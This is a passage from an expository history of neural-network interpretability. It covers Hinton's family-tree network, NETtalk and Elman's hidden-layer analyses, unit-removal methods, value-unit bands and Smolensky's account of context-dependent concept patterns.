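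Hinton proposed describing such units by listing the people for whom each one is active, which avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and training is in effect a search for divisions that make the regularities of the family trees easy to express. There are more than eight million ways to divide 24 people into two sets, and very few have a short description in English. Yet at least three of the six units came close to a division that does, although representing generation requires an intermediate value as well as on and off.

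None of the six units for person 1 encoded sex, the feature most people would probably have listed first. Hinton thought the relationship terms were the likely reason. Each of the 12 terms determines the sex of person 2, since an aunt is always female and a nephew always male, so the network gains nothing from knowing the sex of person 1. One of the six relationship units was devoted entirely to predicting the sex of person 2.

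The family trees support this explanation. Colin and Charlotte have the same father, mother, uncles and aunts. The only other questions about them are who Colin's sister is and who Charlotte's brother is, and the relationship term distinguishes the two. A network could therefore give Colin and Charlotte the same pattern and still answer every question about them correctly. Hinton expected that a term such as "spouse", which applies to both sexes, would have created more pressure to encode the sex of person 1.

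Language models can use a person's sex in many more predictions than this network could. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) examined how several language models represent members of family trees, including the Kennedys. Gender was often the main direction along which the representations varied, and the next few directions carried some information about generation. This fits Hinton's explanation but can't confirm it, because language models differ from his network in so many other ways. The paper also examined directions in activation space, whereas Hinton described single units.

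The network represented sex as a property of the relationship and used it to select an answer. A researcher who expected any competent model of a family to need this distinction, and searched the person units for it, would not have found it there.

### The four held-out facts

Hinton tested the network on the four questions he had left out of training. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. He trained and tested the network twice, starting from different random weights, and it answered all four questions correctly in one run and three in the other.

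The network can't answer these questions from direct associations between inputs and outputs. If the training set omits the fact that Colin's sister is Charlotte, Colin's input unit never occurs together with Charlotte's output unit during training, because no other relationship leads from him to her. His input unit occurs with the output units for his parents, aunts and uncles, so a procedure that learned only which people go together would favor those relatives over Charlotte.

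The features that the hidden units encode make it easy to identify Colin's sister. She must be English, female and in the youngest generation, and only Charlotte fits. Hinton called the kind of step involved a micro-inference. He imagined a unit that turns on when person 1 is old and the relationship links people of the same age, and that then supports the feature "old" for person 2. He considered such a unit an example of coarse coding because it helps with many facts at once.

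The outputs also suggest that the two trees shared their structure. In all four test cases, the network activated the right answer but also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family. The patterns for the two people were nearly the same apart from nationality, so a pattern that activated one partly activated the other.

Four questions are less than 4% of the total, so the test was easy in that respect. Paccanaro and Hinton later acknowledged that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many facts were missing. Their own method represents each person as a vector (a list of numbers) and each relationship as a matrix that turns the vector for person 1 into an approximation of the vector for person 2. It could generally complete all 112 facts after training on 84. The family trees therefore contained more usable regularity than the original network had learned through back-propagation.

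Hinton would have liked to claim that the training set implicitly contained the right generalisations and that the network had extracted them. But that would require a general theory of how to generalise from examples, and he knew of none. He could only show that the procedure produced sensible generalisations in particular cases.

### What training found and what Hinton supplied

Back-propagation gave Hinton's network a nationality unit, a generation unit and a branch unit, each of which can be interpreted on its own. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, attributes to Smolensky the view that the features a network forms may not match those a theorist would propose, and may have no concise psychological interpretation. That may be true of some networks, but this experiment shows that training distributed codes by gradient descent does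 not always produce such features.

But the conditions were unusually favourable to readable units. One input was on at a time, weight decay had removed useless weights, and the person units received nothing from the relationship inputs. If all 36 inputs had fed a single group of 12 hidden units, some might have responded to combinations such as an old person together with the relationship "has-husband", which would have made them much harder to name. The units that Hinton named were also in the first hidden layer, directly above the inputs. He doesn't name the other three person units or the units of the central layer, where information about the person and the relationship first comes together.

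The units' names are also based only on their incoming weights. A unit that varies with generation is a clean variable only if the rest of the network uses it as a measure of generation, and Hinton didn't test this by changing the unit's activation and observing the network's answers. In a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, he said that each new way of displaying a network's weights or activations tended to prove his beliefs about the network wrong.

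Hinton compared the network's features to the terms of a scientific theory. Chemists could state general laws only after grouping very different substances as acids, bases and salts, and he thought the learned features played a similar role. But he added that scientists would not normally accept a theory with a very large number of statistical "laws" whose predictions required heavy computation. On this comparison, one might be able to name a network's features without having a concise account of how it uses them.

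*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws a lesson from 1980s connectionism that gradient descent tends to produce shared, overlapping codes in the intermediate layers. The family-tree network has such a code, because all 24 people are patterns over the same six units. But it is weak evidence that training tends to produce overlapping codes rather than local ones, because a local code would need a separate unit for each person, and Hinton's choice of six units ruled that out. The experiment shows which features back-propagation forms when units have to be shared. A network with 24 or more person units would have been a better test of whether overlapping codes form even when a local code is possible.

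Hinton also supplied the network's division into parts. He connected the person inputs to one group of hidden units and the relationship inputs to another, just as the PDP chapter assigns separate groups to agent and patient. He called his choice of network somewhat arbitrary and said he only wanted to show that at least one arrangement worked. Training determined what the units in each group represented but did not create the groups, so the experiment gives no evidence that gradient descent produces modules in a network that starts without them.

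Because the network represents people separately by role, anyone looking for variables in it will not find a single state that stands for Colin wherever he appears in a fact. Colin as person 1 is a pattern over the six person units, while Colin as person 2 depends on the penultimate layer and its connections to the output. Separate sets of weights produce the two representations, and the design does not require them to be alike.

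Hinton argued that this arrangement helps retrieval. To find the facts in which John is the agent, a network needs a cue for "John as agent", which is more specific than separate cues for John and for agents. He accepted that a complete system would also need to recognise that its different patterns for John refer to the same person. In 1981 he had proposed one standard pattern per concept, with a mechanism to translate between it and the patterns for each role, but the family-tree network doesn't include this.

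### The *Nature* paper

Most readers learned of the experiment from a shorter account in *Nature* that October, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The paper described the procedure and used the family trees as one of two main examples. It reported that the network generalised correctly to the four facts left out of training, but didn't mention the run that missed one or the absence of a unit for sex.

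Rumelhart and colleagues focused on hidden units when explaining what was new. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, also had units between input and output, but a designer fixed those units' incoming connections by hand, so they learned no representations. Back-propagation adjusts these connections too, which determines when each hidden unit is active. The researchers equated this with deciding what the unit represents.

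The other main example was a network that detects whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its centre. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so the task needs a hidden layer. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, the network had learned a solution that used only two hidden units. The weights into each hidden unit from mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row produces a total of zero. The sizes for the three pairs of positions are in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row cancels out. A small negative bias keeps both hidden units off for a symmetrical row, which leaves the output unit on.

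The two hidden units have the same weights with opposite signs, so every asymmetrical row turns on exactly one of them, which then switches the output off. There are 56 such rows, and reversing a row changes which unit it turns on, so each unit responds to 28 of them. Each unit is off for the other 28 asymmetrical rows as well as for all eight symmetrical ones. So although every weight in this network can be explained, neither hidden unit alone represents symmetry, the property the network was trained to detect. Symmetry corresponds to both units being off together.

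Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. They had seen this cause serious trouble only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more usually solved the problem. They did not consider the procedure a plausible model of learning in the brain. They credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with discovering variants independently, and Batalha, in his annotations to Hinton's paper, notes that Paul Werbos had explored the core idea earlier.

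### Hinton's later view of the network

Since 2023, Hinton has presented this experiment as the start of the line of work that led to today's language models. The abstract of his keynote to computational linguists, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), refers to a forty-year history of neural network language models. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, he discussed a tiny language model from 1985 and argued that large language models can be seen as its descendants.

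Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports a similar talk in which Hinton said the model predicted the last word of three-word strings and learned from 100 examples. These details match the family-tree network. Hinton also said the model had about 1,000 weights, which is rather high, since the published layer sizes imply 576 connections and 54 biases.

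The two methods being compared are similar. In both, an arbitrary symbol activates a learned set of features, the features of several symbols interact to predict the next symbol, and the prediction error trains all the weights. Hinton says that the model combined two theories of meaning that had seemed incompatible, one defining a word by its features and the other by its relations to other words. The 1986 paper opens by contrasting the same two theories, so this is not an interpretation he added long afterwards.

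Other parts of the later account are less evident in the original paper. It describes the task as completing a proposition, and Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any one of the three terms from the other two. He settled for predicting the third term from the first two, the feature that most resembles a modern language model, because a larger network would have learned more slowly.

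According to the Bristol abstract, researchers could see which features the 1985 model had learned, and how they interacted, because the model was tiny. Large models descend from it, but that doesn't mean they can be understood in the same way.

One of the two kinds of doubt raised about Hinton's reading concerns his further claim that people understand language in much the same way as these models. Buntz contrasts this claim with the view of the linguist Noam Chomsky that human language depends on innate structures that AI systems lack. This dispute is about people, so Chomsky could be right even if large language models do descend from the family-tree network.

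The other doubt is how much Hinton foresaw. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. He isn't sure that even Hinton had the whole picture then, and thinks the power of current language models was only vaguely implicit in the approach.

The 1986 paper gives some support to both men. In a footnote, Hinton observed that words are much like his input units, because they stand for concepts but indicate very little about how to represent them. He added that real language would need a far more complex process than his simulation, because many words, such as "bank", are ambiguous. A network would have to use the meaning of the whole phrase or sentence, rather than convert each word to its meaning separately, as his did with people and relationships.

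## What early researchers found when they analysed hidden layers

Hinton could interpret some units of the family-tree network from their incoming weights because only one person input was on at a time. When several inputs are on at once, a hidden unit's activation depends on their combination, so a diagram of its weights shows much less. From the late 1980s, researchers therefore recorded the activations in trained hidden layers and used statistical methods to look for patterns in them.

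### Clustering the patterns in NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. Its input is a window of seven letters, and it was trained to produce the phoneme for the middle one. Each position in the window has 29 units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 input units. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Most output units stand for features of articulation, such as whether a sound is nasal. The network has 18,629 weights, including a threshold for every unit.

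After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech, the network chose the right phoneme 95% of the time. Without further training, it scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child. On the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary, a version with 120 hidden units reached 98%. A version with no hidden units levelled off at 82%, which means that much of English pronunciation doesn't require a hidden layer.

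Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed an 80-unit version that scored 95% on the dictionary words. About a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, and a few others had equally clear roles, but most took part in more than one regularity. The researchers then compared whole patterns:

1. They recorded the hidden activations for each letter of each word.
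2. They sorted the records by letter-to-sound correspondence, such as *c* pronounced as /k/, and averaged each set. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers.
3. They treated each list as a point in an 80-dimensional space. The distance between points a and b is √(Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²), where i runs over the hidden units.
4. They joined the closest points into groups, then joined the closest groups, until a single tree contained all 79 points. They took the distance between two groups to be the distance between their farthest members.

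The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowel correspondences were grouped by letter, while consonant correspondences were grouped more by similarity of sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights, and the researchers couldn't match units in one network with units in another. All three still produced the same hierarchies, apart from some details. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, add that the organisation of the vowels was very robust, while the consonants varied more between networks.

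Two networks can produce the same groupings even when their individual units respond differently, because the distance formula ignores how a difference is spread over units. Suppose a vowel and a consonant differ by 0.5 on one hidden unit in the first network. In the second, they differ by 0.3 on one unit and 0.4 on another. The distance is 0.5 in both cases, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5², so a cluster analysis treats the two networks alike. Cluster analysis is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it can't show whether a network represents a distinction with one unit or many.

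Some of NETtalk's tree may also come from the codes the experimenters chose. All the correspondences for *a* activate the same middle input unit, which would bring their hidden patterns closer together even with random weights. At the output, vowels have features for height, while most consonants have features such as "stop" or "nasal", so training had to produce different hidden patterns for the two groups. The three networks shared these codes, so their agreement doesn't show how much of the tree would remain without them.

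### Word classes in Elman's network

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit and its own output unit, so nothing in the codes distinguished nouns from verbs. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and ran them together without breaks.

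Elman's simple recurrent network has a short-term memory. After each word, it copies the activations of its 150 hidden units to 150 context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. The hidden pattern therefore depends on both the current word and the words before it. Several words can usually come next, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean the proportions matched exactly.

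He then froze the weights, ran the roughly 27,000 words through the network once more and saved the hidden-layer pattern for each one. He averaged the patterns for each of the 29 distinct words and clustered the averages into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It grouped the verbs by whether they take a direct object and divided the nouns into animate and inanimate. Among the animate nouns, it separated humans from animals, and large animals from small ones.

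Elman notes in a footnote that, as Tony Plate pointed out, averaging could produce such groups even without learning. Nouns of the same class follow the same kinds of words, so their hidden patterns contain similar traces of what came before. Averaged over all contexts, two such nouns will look alike whether or not training has given them similar codes. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual patterns. The larger tree had the same structure, and no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch.

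This answers the objection to averaging, but the preceding word could still account for some of the grouping in the individual patterns. Clustering the patterns of an untrained network would have shown how much.

Another of Elman's tests shows how strong the effect of context can be. He replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran new sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the same place in the tree as "man". Elman had left two input units spare. If "zog" used one of them, that unit had always been off during training, so its weights had never changed, and the position of "zog" would have come from the context units. These units evidently carried information about which kind of word was likely, so the network could place "zog" among the human nouns without a learned code for it.

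### Principal components and sentence structure

A cluster tree shows which patterns are similar but not how the network moves from one to the next. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used principal component analysis to follow that movement. This method replaces the axes of the activation space, one per unit, with new axes along the directions in which the patterns vary most.

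The procedure starts with a set of saved hidden patterns h and their average m. From these one computes the covariance matrix C, which records how much each pair of units varies together, and then finds the directions v that satisfy

C·v = λ·v

Each λ is the variance of the patterns along its direction. The first component is the direction with the largest λ, the second has the next largest, and so on. A pattern's position along a component is v·(h − m), a weighted sum over all the units. For example, if two units with equal variance always rise and fall together, the first component is proportional to their sum, and their difference doesn't vary.

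Elman analysed a network that predicted words in sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats". The verb "feed" has to agree with "boys" although another noun and verb come between them. The network had 70 hidden units between two layers of ten units each. It could not learn the task from the full range of sentences at once, so Elman started with simple ones and raised the share of complex sentences in stages to 75%.

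Elman compared the hidden patterns for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", two sentences absent from training. Along the second principal component, the patterns diverged at the first noun, stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which it no longer matters to the choice of next word whether the first noun was singular or plural. The difference lasted as long as the task required it, which is better evidence that it played a role in the task than similarity between patterns alone.

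The first and eleventh principal components together tracked the depth of embedding. Each clause followed a path of roughly the same shape, but the path for a relative clause was shifted from that of the main clause, and the path for a clause nested inside it was shifted again. This representation of depth degraded after about three levels.

The eleventh component accounts for less variance than ten others, so variance is a poor guide to what matters for grammar. Nor does each component represent a single grammatical feature. The first helped to indicate depth but also, together with the third, separated verbs that need an object from those that do not. Elman noted that the method is limited to finding straight directions, while later layers can combine them in nonlinear ways.

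### What a cluster diagram leaves open

Clustering will arrange any set of points into a tree, even random ones. It also uses only the hidden activations and ignores the weights leading out of the hidden layer, which determine how a pattern affects the output.

Suppose an output unit adds the activations of two hidden units with equal weights. The patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are far apart, so a cluster analysis would put them in different groups, but they have the same effect on the output unit. The patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6) are close together but have different effects.

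Elman's 1991 network contained distinctions that its task did not need. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", nothing from the earlier clauses affects which words can follow, yet the hidden patterns for the two relative clauses differed. He points to a similar result in *Graded State Machines* (1991), for which Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a simple recurrent network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a set of states with rules for moving between them. According to Elman, that network's hidden patterns corresponded to the grammar's states but also recorded the route by which the network had reached each state, information it did not use for the task.

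Churchland and Sejnowski describe a network that computed the curvature of a surface from its shading. When the researchers tested its hidden units with simple images, the units responded much like cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to bars and edges. The units helped calculate curvature, although many people had assumed that such cells detect the boundaries of objects. Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that determining a unit's function requires examining where its output goes as well as what it responds to.

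NETtalk rarely confused vowels with consonants, so some difference between the hidden patterns for vowels and consonants must have affected its output. The cluster tree doesn't show which difference that was, and it may not have been the one that contributed most to the distances between patterns. Finding it would require changing the hidden patterns and observing the output, which later researchers did systematically.

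### Removing units and tracing contributions

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1989), did intervene, by removing units. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's error on the training set. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. They instead imagined a coefficient αᵢ that multiplies the unit's output, so that αᵢ = 1 leaves the unit alone and αᵢ = 0 removes it. The estimate of relevance is −∂E/∂αᵢ at αᵢ = 1, which a procedure much like back-propagation can compute for all units together. It assumes that the error would keep changing at the same rate all the way to αᵢ = 0.

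To build a "skeleton" network, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network until its outputs were close enough to the targets, removed the unit with the lowest estimated relevance, then repeated both steps. In one test, the correct output always matched input A and matched inputs B and C less reliably. The average weights from A, B and C were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, which roughly followed the correlations, but the estimated relevance was 0.46 for A and close to zero for the other inputs. A researcher who judged by the weights would have thought that B mattered, although the network could do without it.

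In another task, a network was given seven features of each train and had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Either of two pairs of features is enough to do this, but the trained network used nearly all seven, because six were partly correlated with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two in 100 separate runs and ended with one of the sufficient pairs every time, whereas random removal would do so in 9.5% of runs. The trimmed network therefore shows which inputs can solve the task, but not how the original network solved it.

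Some early researchers were surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required level, even without retraining, and inferred that the network had not spread its solution over all the available units. Redundancy could also explain this result. If two units carry the same information and either is sufficient, removing one does little harm, so testing one unit at a time makes both seem unimportant. Segee (1991) found no such protection in networks that computed a sine function. Networks that kept all their units tolerated the loss of a single weight no better than trimmed networks, although they had considerably more weights.

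Sanger's contribution analysis (1989), which Elman lists among the available techniques, takes outgoing weights into account without removing anything. A hidden unit's contribution to an output unit is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. An active unit with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, even if its activation is informative to an observer. Researchers can then look for patterns in the contributions instead of the activations. But a contribution is one term in a sum, and other terms may cancel it, so a large contribution doesn't prove that the output would change if the unit were absent.

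### Units that could be read

In NETtalk and Elman's networks, regularities were easier to find in the arrangement of whole activation patterns than in single units. Even these regularities did not always take the form researchers expected. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser (1988) found that the representations in their speech networks only sometimes matched existing categories.

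Some single hidden units did have identifiable roles, such as NETtalk's vowel unit and the nationality unit in the family-tree network. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units to turn its output on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit responded to the general rule (A and B on) and the other to the single exception (all inputs off). Over 100 runs, their measure of relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, which is a sensible ranking.

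Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues reported a more systematic exception in 1995. Their networks used "value units", which have a bell-shaped activation function, so a unit is most active when its total input is near a particular value and less active when the input is higher or lower. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) explains how to analyse these networks. For each hidden unit, the analyst plots a dot for every training pattern, placed horizontally by the unit's activation and vertically at random to keep the dots from covering one another. The dots often fall into separate vertical bands, and the analyst then looks for properties that all the patterns in a band share. In a network that judged logic problems, some bands corresponded to the type of logical connective in the problem.

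Piercey and Dawson applied the method to a version of Hinton's family-tree task with six families and 312 questions. Their input code already specified each person's family, sex and generation, so the network did not have to discover them. One of the six hidden units had six bands, one for each family. Another separated questions with male answers from those with female answers. Most bands in the other units had less natural meanings. For example, one band combined questions about the spouse of a first-generation person with questions about the parents of a second-generation person.

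The question "Who is Victoria's father?" falls into one band on each of the four units that do not represent the family. These bands contain 156, 12, 36 and 156 questions, and only one position in the tree fits all four. Piercey and Dawson regarded this as coarse coding. In this example, though, two of the bands are enough to identify the position. The band of 12 contains only questions about Victoria's parents, or their counterparts in the other families, and one of the bands of 156 contains only questions with male answers.

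Berkeley had argued that readable bands made the units of such networks more like the symbols of a conventional program. Piercey and Dawson replied that one must also consider how the network combines the units. An observer can identify the family from the six-band unit alone, but a second unit also carries information about the family and has a separate band for each of three of the six families. Piercey and Dawson took one of these three as an example. They argued that the network needs both units to output that family's code, and that removing the six-band unit would cause errors even though an observer could still identify the family from the second. They did not report removing the unit to test this.

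## Smolensky's account of concepts as context-dependent patterns

Berkeley compared the units of his trained networks to the symbols of a conventional program. Smolensky (1988) had already proposed, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, that symbols correspond to patterns over many units. In his account, the pattern for a concept such as "coffee" changes with the context, so a description of the network in terms of coffee and cups is only approximate. If he was right, someone who searches a network for the part that stands for coffee may find several related patterns instead of one. Smolensky aimed to state this position clearly, not to prove it, and thought that a substantial empirical test of connectionist alternatives to the symbolic view was probably at least a decade away.

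### The subsymbolic hypothesis

A novice at physics applies rules from a textbook one step at a time, while an expert often sees the answer directly. Perception, fluent speech and practised movement also happen without conscious rules. Smolensky called whatever produces such behaviour the intuitive processor. The symbolic tradition assumed that it too follows rules, only unconsciously, and that the symbols in those rules stand for the concepts people use when they talk about the task. His alternative, the subsymbolic hypothesis, has three parts:

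1. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and it changes according to an equation whose parameters are the weights.
2. The concepts that people consciously use have distributed representations, while single units stand for finer features.
3. A complete, formal and precise description is generally feasible only in terms of the units, not in terms of the concepts.

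A symbolic program gives its symbols simple meanings and gets its power from complicated operations on them. Smolensky concluded that the meanings in a connectionist network have to be more complicated, because each unit's operation is very simple. He granted that a network with one unit per word-like concept could explain simple effects, such as how quickly people name things. But he asserted without proof that such a network could not feasibly represent the structures needed to answer questions or judge grammar.

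In the past-tense model, for example, one input feature is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a property of how the mouth forms three successive sounds. The model represents the verb "go" as a large pattern over such features. People who use the verb are aware of "go" and "went", but not of the features, which the modellers adapted from phonetic theory.

Smolensky admitted that nobody had a general way to find out which fine-grained features the mind uses. He suggested borrowing them from existing theories, analysing the hidden units of trained networks, or working backwards from human judgments of similarity. NETtalk's hidden units mostly fit his hypothesis, since most took part in several regularities, but the nationality unit in Hinton's family-tree network doesn't, because it corresponds to an everyday concept.

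### Three levels of description

The hypothesis places connectionist models at what Smolensky called the subconceptual level. This level lies between the conceptual level, which describes a system in terms of concepts such as coffee, verbs or electrical laws, and the neural level, which describes neurons and synapses.

Critics sometimes dismissed connectionist models because they left out so much of the brain. Smolensky agreed that the differences are large. Neurons have positions in space and send discrete signals of many types, whereas the units in a typical model have no location and exchange a single kind of continuous signal. But he replied that the models were not meant to describe neurons. They operate more like the brain than like a symbolic program, but modellers base the meanings they assign to the units mostly on theories of the task, not on neuroscience.

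Smolensky compared the relation between concepts and units to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics. The higher-level laws work well under certain conditions, and the lower-level theory is needed to explain when and why they fail. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, a high-level program translates exactly into machine instructions, so one can predict the program's output without knowing anything about the machine.

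Smolensky illustrated this with a network that he and Riley had built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One group of units represents whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each unit in a second group, called a knowledge atom, represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over all the atoms whose combinations conform to it, and no single unit stands for the law.

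The network searches for the state that best satisfies all its constraints together, using a measure of fit that Smolensky called harmony. If the question has one correct answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer. It settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a program that applies rules one by one. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can and may violate Ohm's law.

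An observer who tested the network only on proper questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it contained Ohm's law as a rule. But its designers built in the expertise, and they could state what each knowledge atom means. The example shows that a law can be spread over many units, but it doesn't show that training tends to spread laws this way.

Smolensky expected conceptual descriptions to be more accurate for conscious reasoning. A network that could process language could store a verbal rule as a pattern, retrieve it and carry it out. A description in terms of the rule would then be reasonably precise. He discussed this case in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), and acknowledged in 1988 that connectionists could not yet build such a network.

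### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

The best-known example in the article came from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic who defended the symbolic approach and debated connectionism at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. He suggested finding the connectionist representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky carried out the subtraction with a list of imagined features, then asked what would happen if one started with a can, a tree or a man instead of a cup.

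Smolensky gave features only for the cup. The table uses his list and adds plausible features for a can of roasted beans and a tree bearing coffee berries. Each entry is a feature's value with coffee minus its value without coffee.

| Feature | Cup | Can | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
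| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt odour | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Small rounded solids | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Rounded solids touching metal | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Red fruit on branches | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metal cylinder | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Trunk and leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

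The subtraction removes the container or the tree, as Pylyshyn intended, but leaves a different coffee pattern in each case. Coffee from the cup shares a burnt odour with coffee from the can, which shares small rounded solids with coffee from the tree, but the cup and tree patterns have nothing in common. Smolensky called this kind of similarity a family resemblance.

Some features depend on both the coffee and the cup. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" is in the coffee pattern only because it disappears when the coffee does. Adding the coffee pattern taken from the cup to the pattern for an empty can would represent a metal cylinder containing hot brown liquid that touches porcelain.

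In a symbolic expression, the symbol for coffee stays the same, and its context is the other symbols around it. In Smolensky's account, the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. He thought the different patterns could still function in many of the ways one symbol does, because the features they share have similar effects on the rest of the network.

The amount of variation depends on how much of the pattern comes from combinations. Let X be the pattern for some object without coffee, C the part that coffee adds in every context, and I(X) the part that depends on the particular combination. Then

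pattern for X with coffee = X + C + I(X)

Subtracting X leaves C + I(X). If I(X) is zero for every object, all the remainders are the same and the network has one coffee pattern. In the table, C is zero because no feature appears in all three remainders. But suppose the network also had a unit that was on whenever coffee was present. C would then consist of that unit, and the network could use it as a variable for coffee in every context, even though the rest of the pattern changed. Smolensky's example shows that a concept's whole pattern can vary between contexts, but it doesn't rule out a constant part within it.

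Smolensky also made up the features in his example, so it can't show how much of a concept's pattern stays constant across contexts in a trained network. Elman's word-prediction network offers some evidence, since every occurrence of a word fell in that word's branch of the cluster tree, whatever came before it. But each word's input unit made the same contribution to the hidden layer every time the word appeared, which may explain some of this clustering.

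### Arithmetic with word vectors

In 2013, researchers popularised similar arithmetic using word vectors, lists of numbers that a simple network learns by predicting which words occur near one another. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose closest word, excluding those three, is "queen".

The calculation takes a remainder from one case and adds it to another, the step that went wrong when the coffee from the cup was added to the can. It works for "queen" if a king differs from a man in roughly the same way as a queen differs from a woman. A rough match is enough because the result only has to be closer to "queen" than to any other remaining word. A correct analogy is therefore weaker evidence for a constant direction than it may seem.

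These vectors also differ from Smolensky's patterns in that each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The vector for "coffee" is the same next to "cup" as next to "tree". Before any subtraction takes place, the method has already removed the variation Smolensky described.

In a modern language model, the internal activations at a word depend on the text before it, so researchers can apply Pylyshyn's procedure to the same word in different contexts. They can take pairs of texts that differ only in whether a concept is present, subtract one text's activations from the other's, and compare the remainders, often by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two remainders point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the coffee patterns in the table, it is 0.26 for cup and can, 0.41 for can and tree, and 0 for cup and tree.

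Averaging the remainders always gives some direction, even if it doesn't resemble the remainder from any single context. In the table, the average is two-thirds for burnt odour and small rounded solids and one-third for the other six surviving features, which doesn't match the pattern for coffee in any of the three cases. A better test is to find the direction in some contexts and try it in others.

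### Units and concepts as two coordinate systems

Even if each concept had one fixed pattern, describing a network in terms of concepts might still be inexact. Smolensky considered how this description relates to one in terms of units in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, his chapter in the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's PDP collection. One can treat units and concepts as two coordinate systems for the same states, just as one can give a position on a map by distances north and east or by distances along two diagonal roads.

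Suppose a layer has two units with activations u₁ and u₂. Concept A is the pattern (1, 1) and concept B is the pattern (1, −1). A state containing an amount a of the first and b of the second is

u₁ = a + b  
u₂ = a − b

The translation also works in reverse, with a = ½(u₁ + u₂) and b = ½(u₁ − u₂), so every state has exactly one description in each system. This would not be true if A and B were multiples of the same pattern or if there were a third concept.

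Now let the layer feed two further units, which use the same patterns for A and B and simply add their weighted inputs:

v₁ = 2u₁ + u₂ = 3a + b  
v₂ = u₁ + 2u₂ = 3a − b

In terms of concepts, the new amounts are a′ = 3a and b′ = b. One could replace the original units with one unit for A and one for B, connected by weights of 3 and 1. Smolensky states the general result that in linear networks, where each activation is a weighted sum, the laws for concepts have the same form as the laws for units, and neither coordinate system is more fundamental to the computation.

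Most useful networks are nonlinear. Suppose the two further units also replace any negative total with zero. The table compares the resulting amounts of A and B with those the linear law predicts.

| Input (a, b) | Unit activations (v₁, v₂) | Actual result (a′, b′) | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B alone (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
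| Both (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The concept-level law is exact for A alone and for A and B together, but fails for B alone, which now produces some A as well. Each unit still follows one simple rule, adding its inputs and replacing a negative total with zero. Describing the same behaviour in terms of concepts requires knowing how much of A and B is present together, because the cut-off applies to each unit's total, not to each concept.

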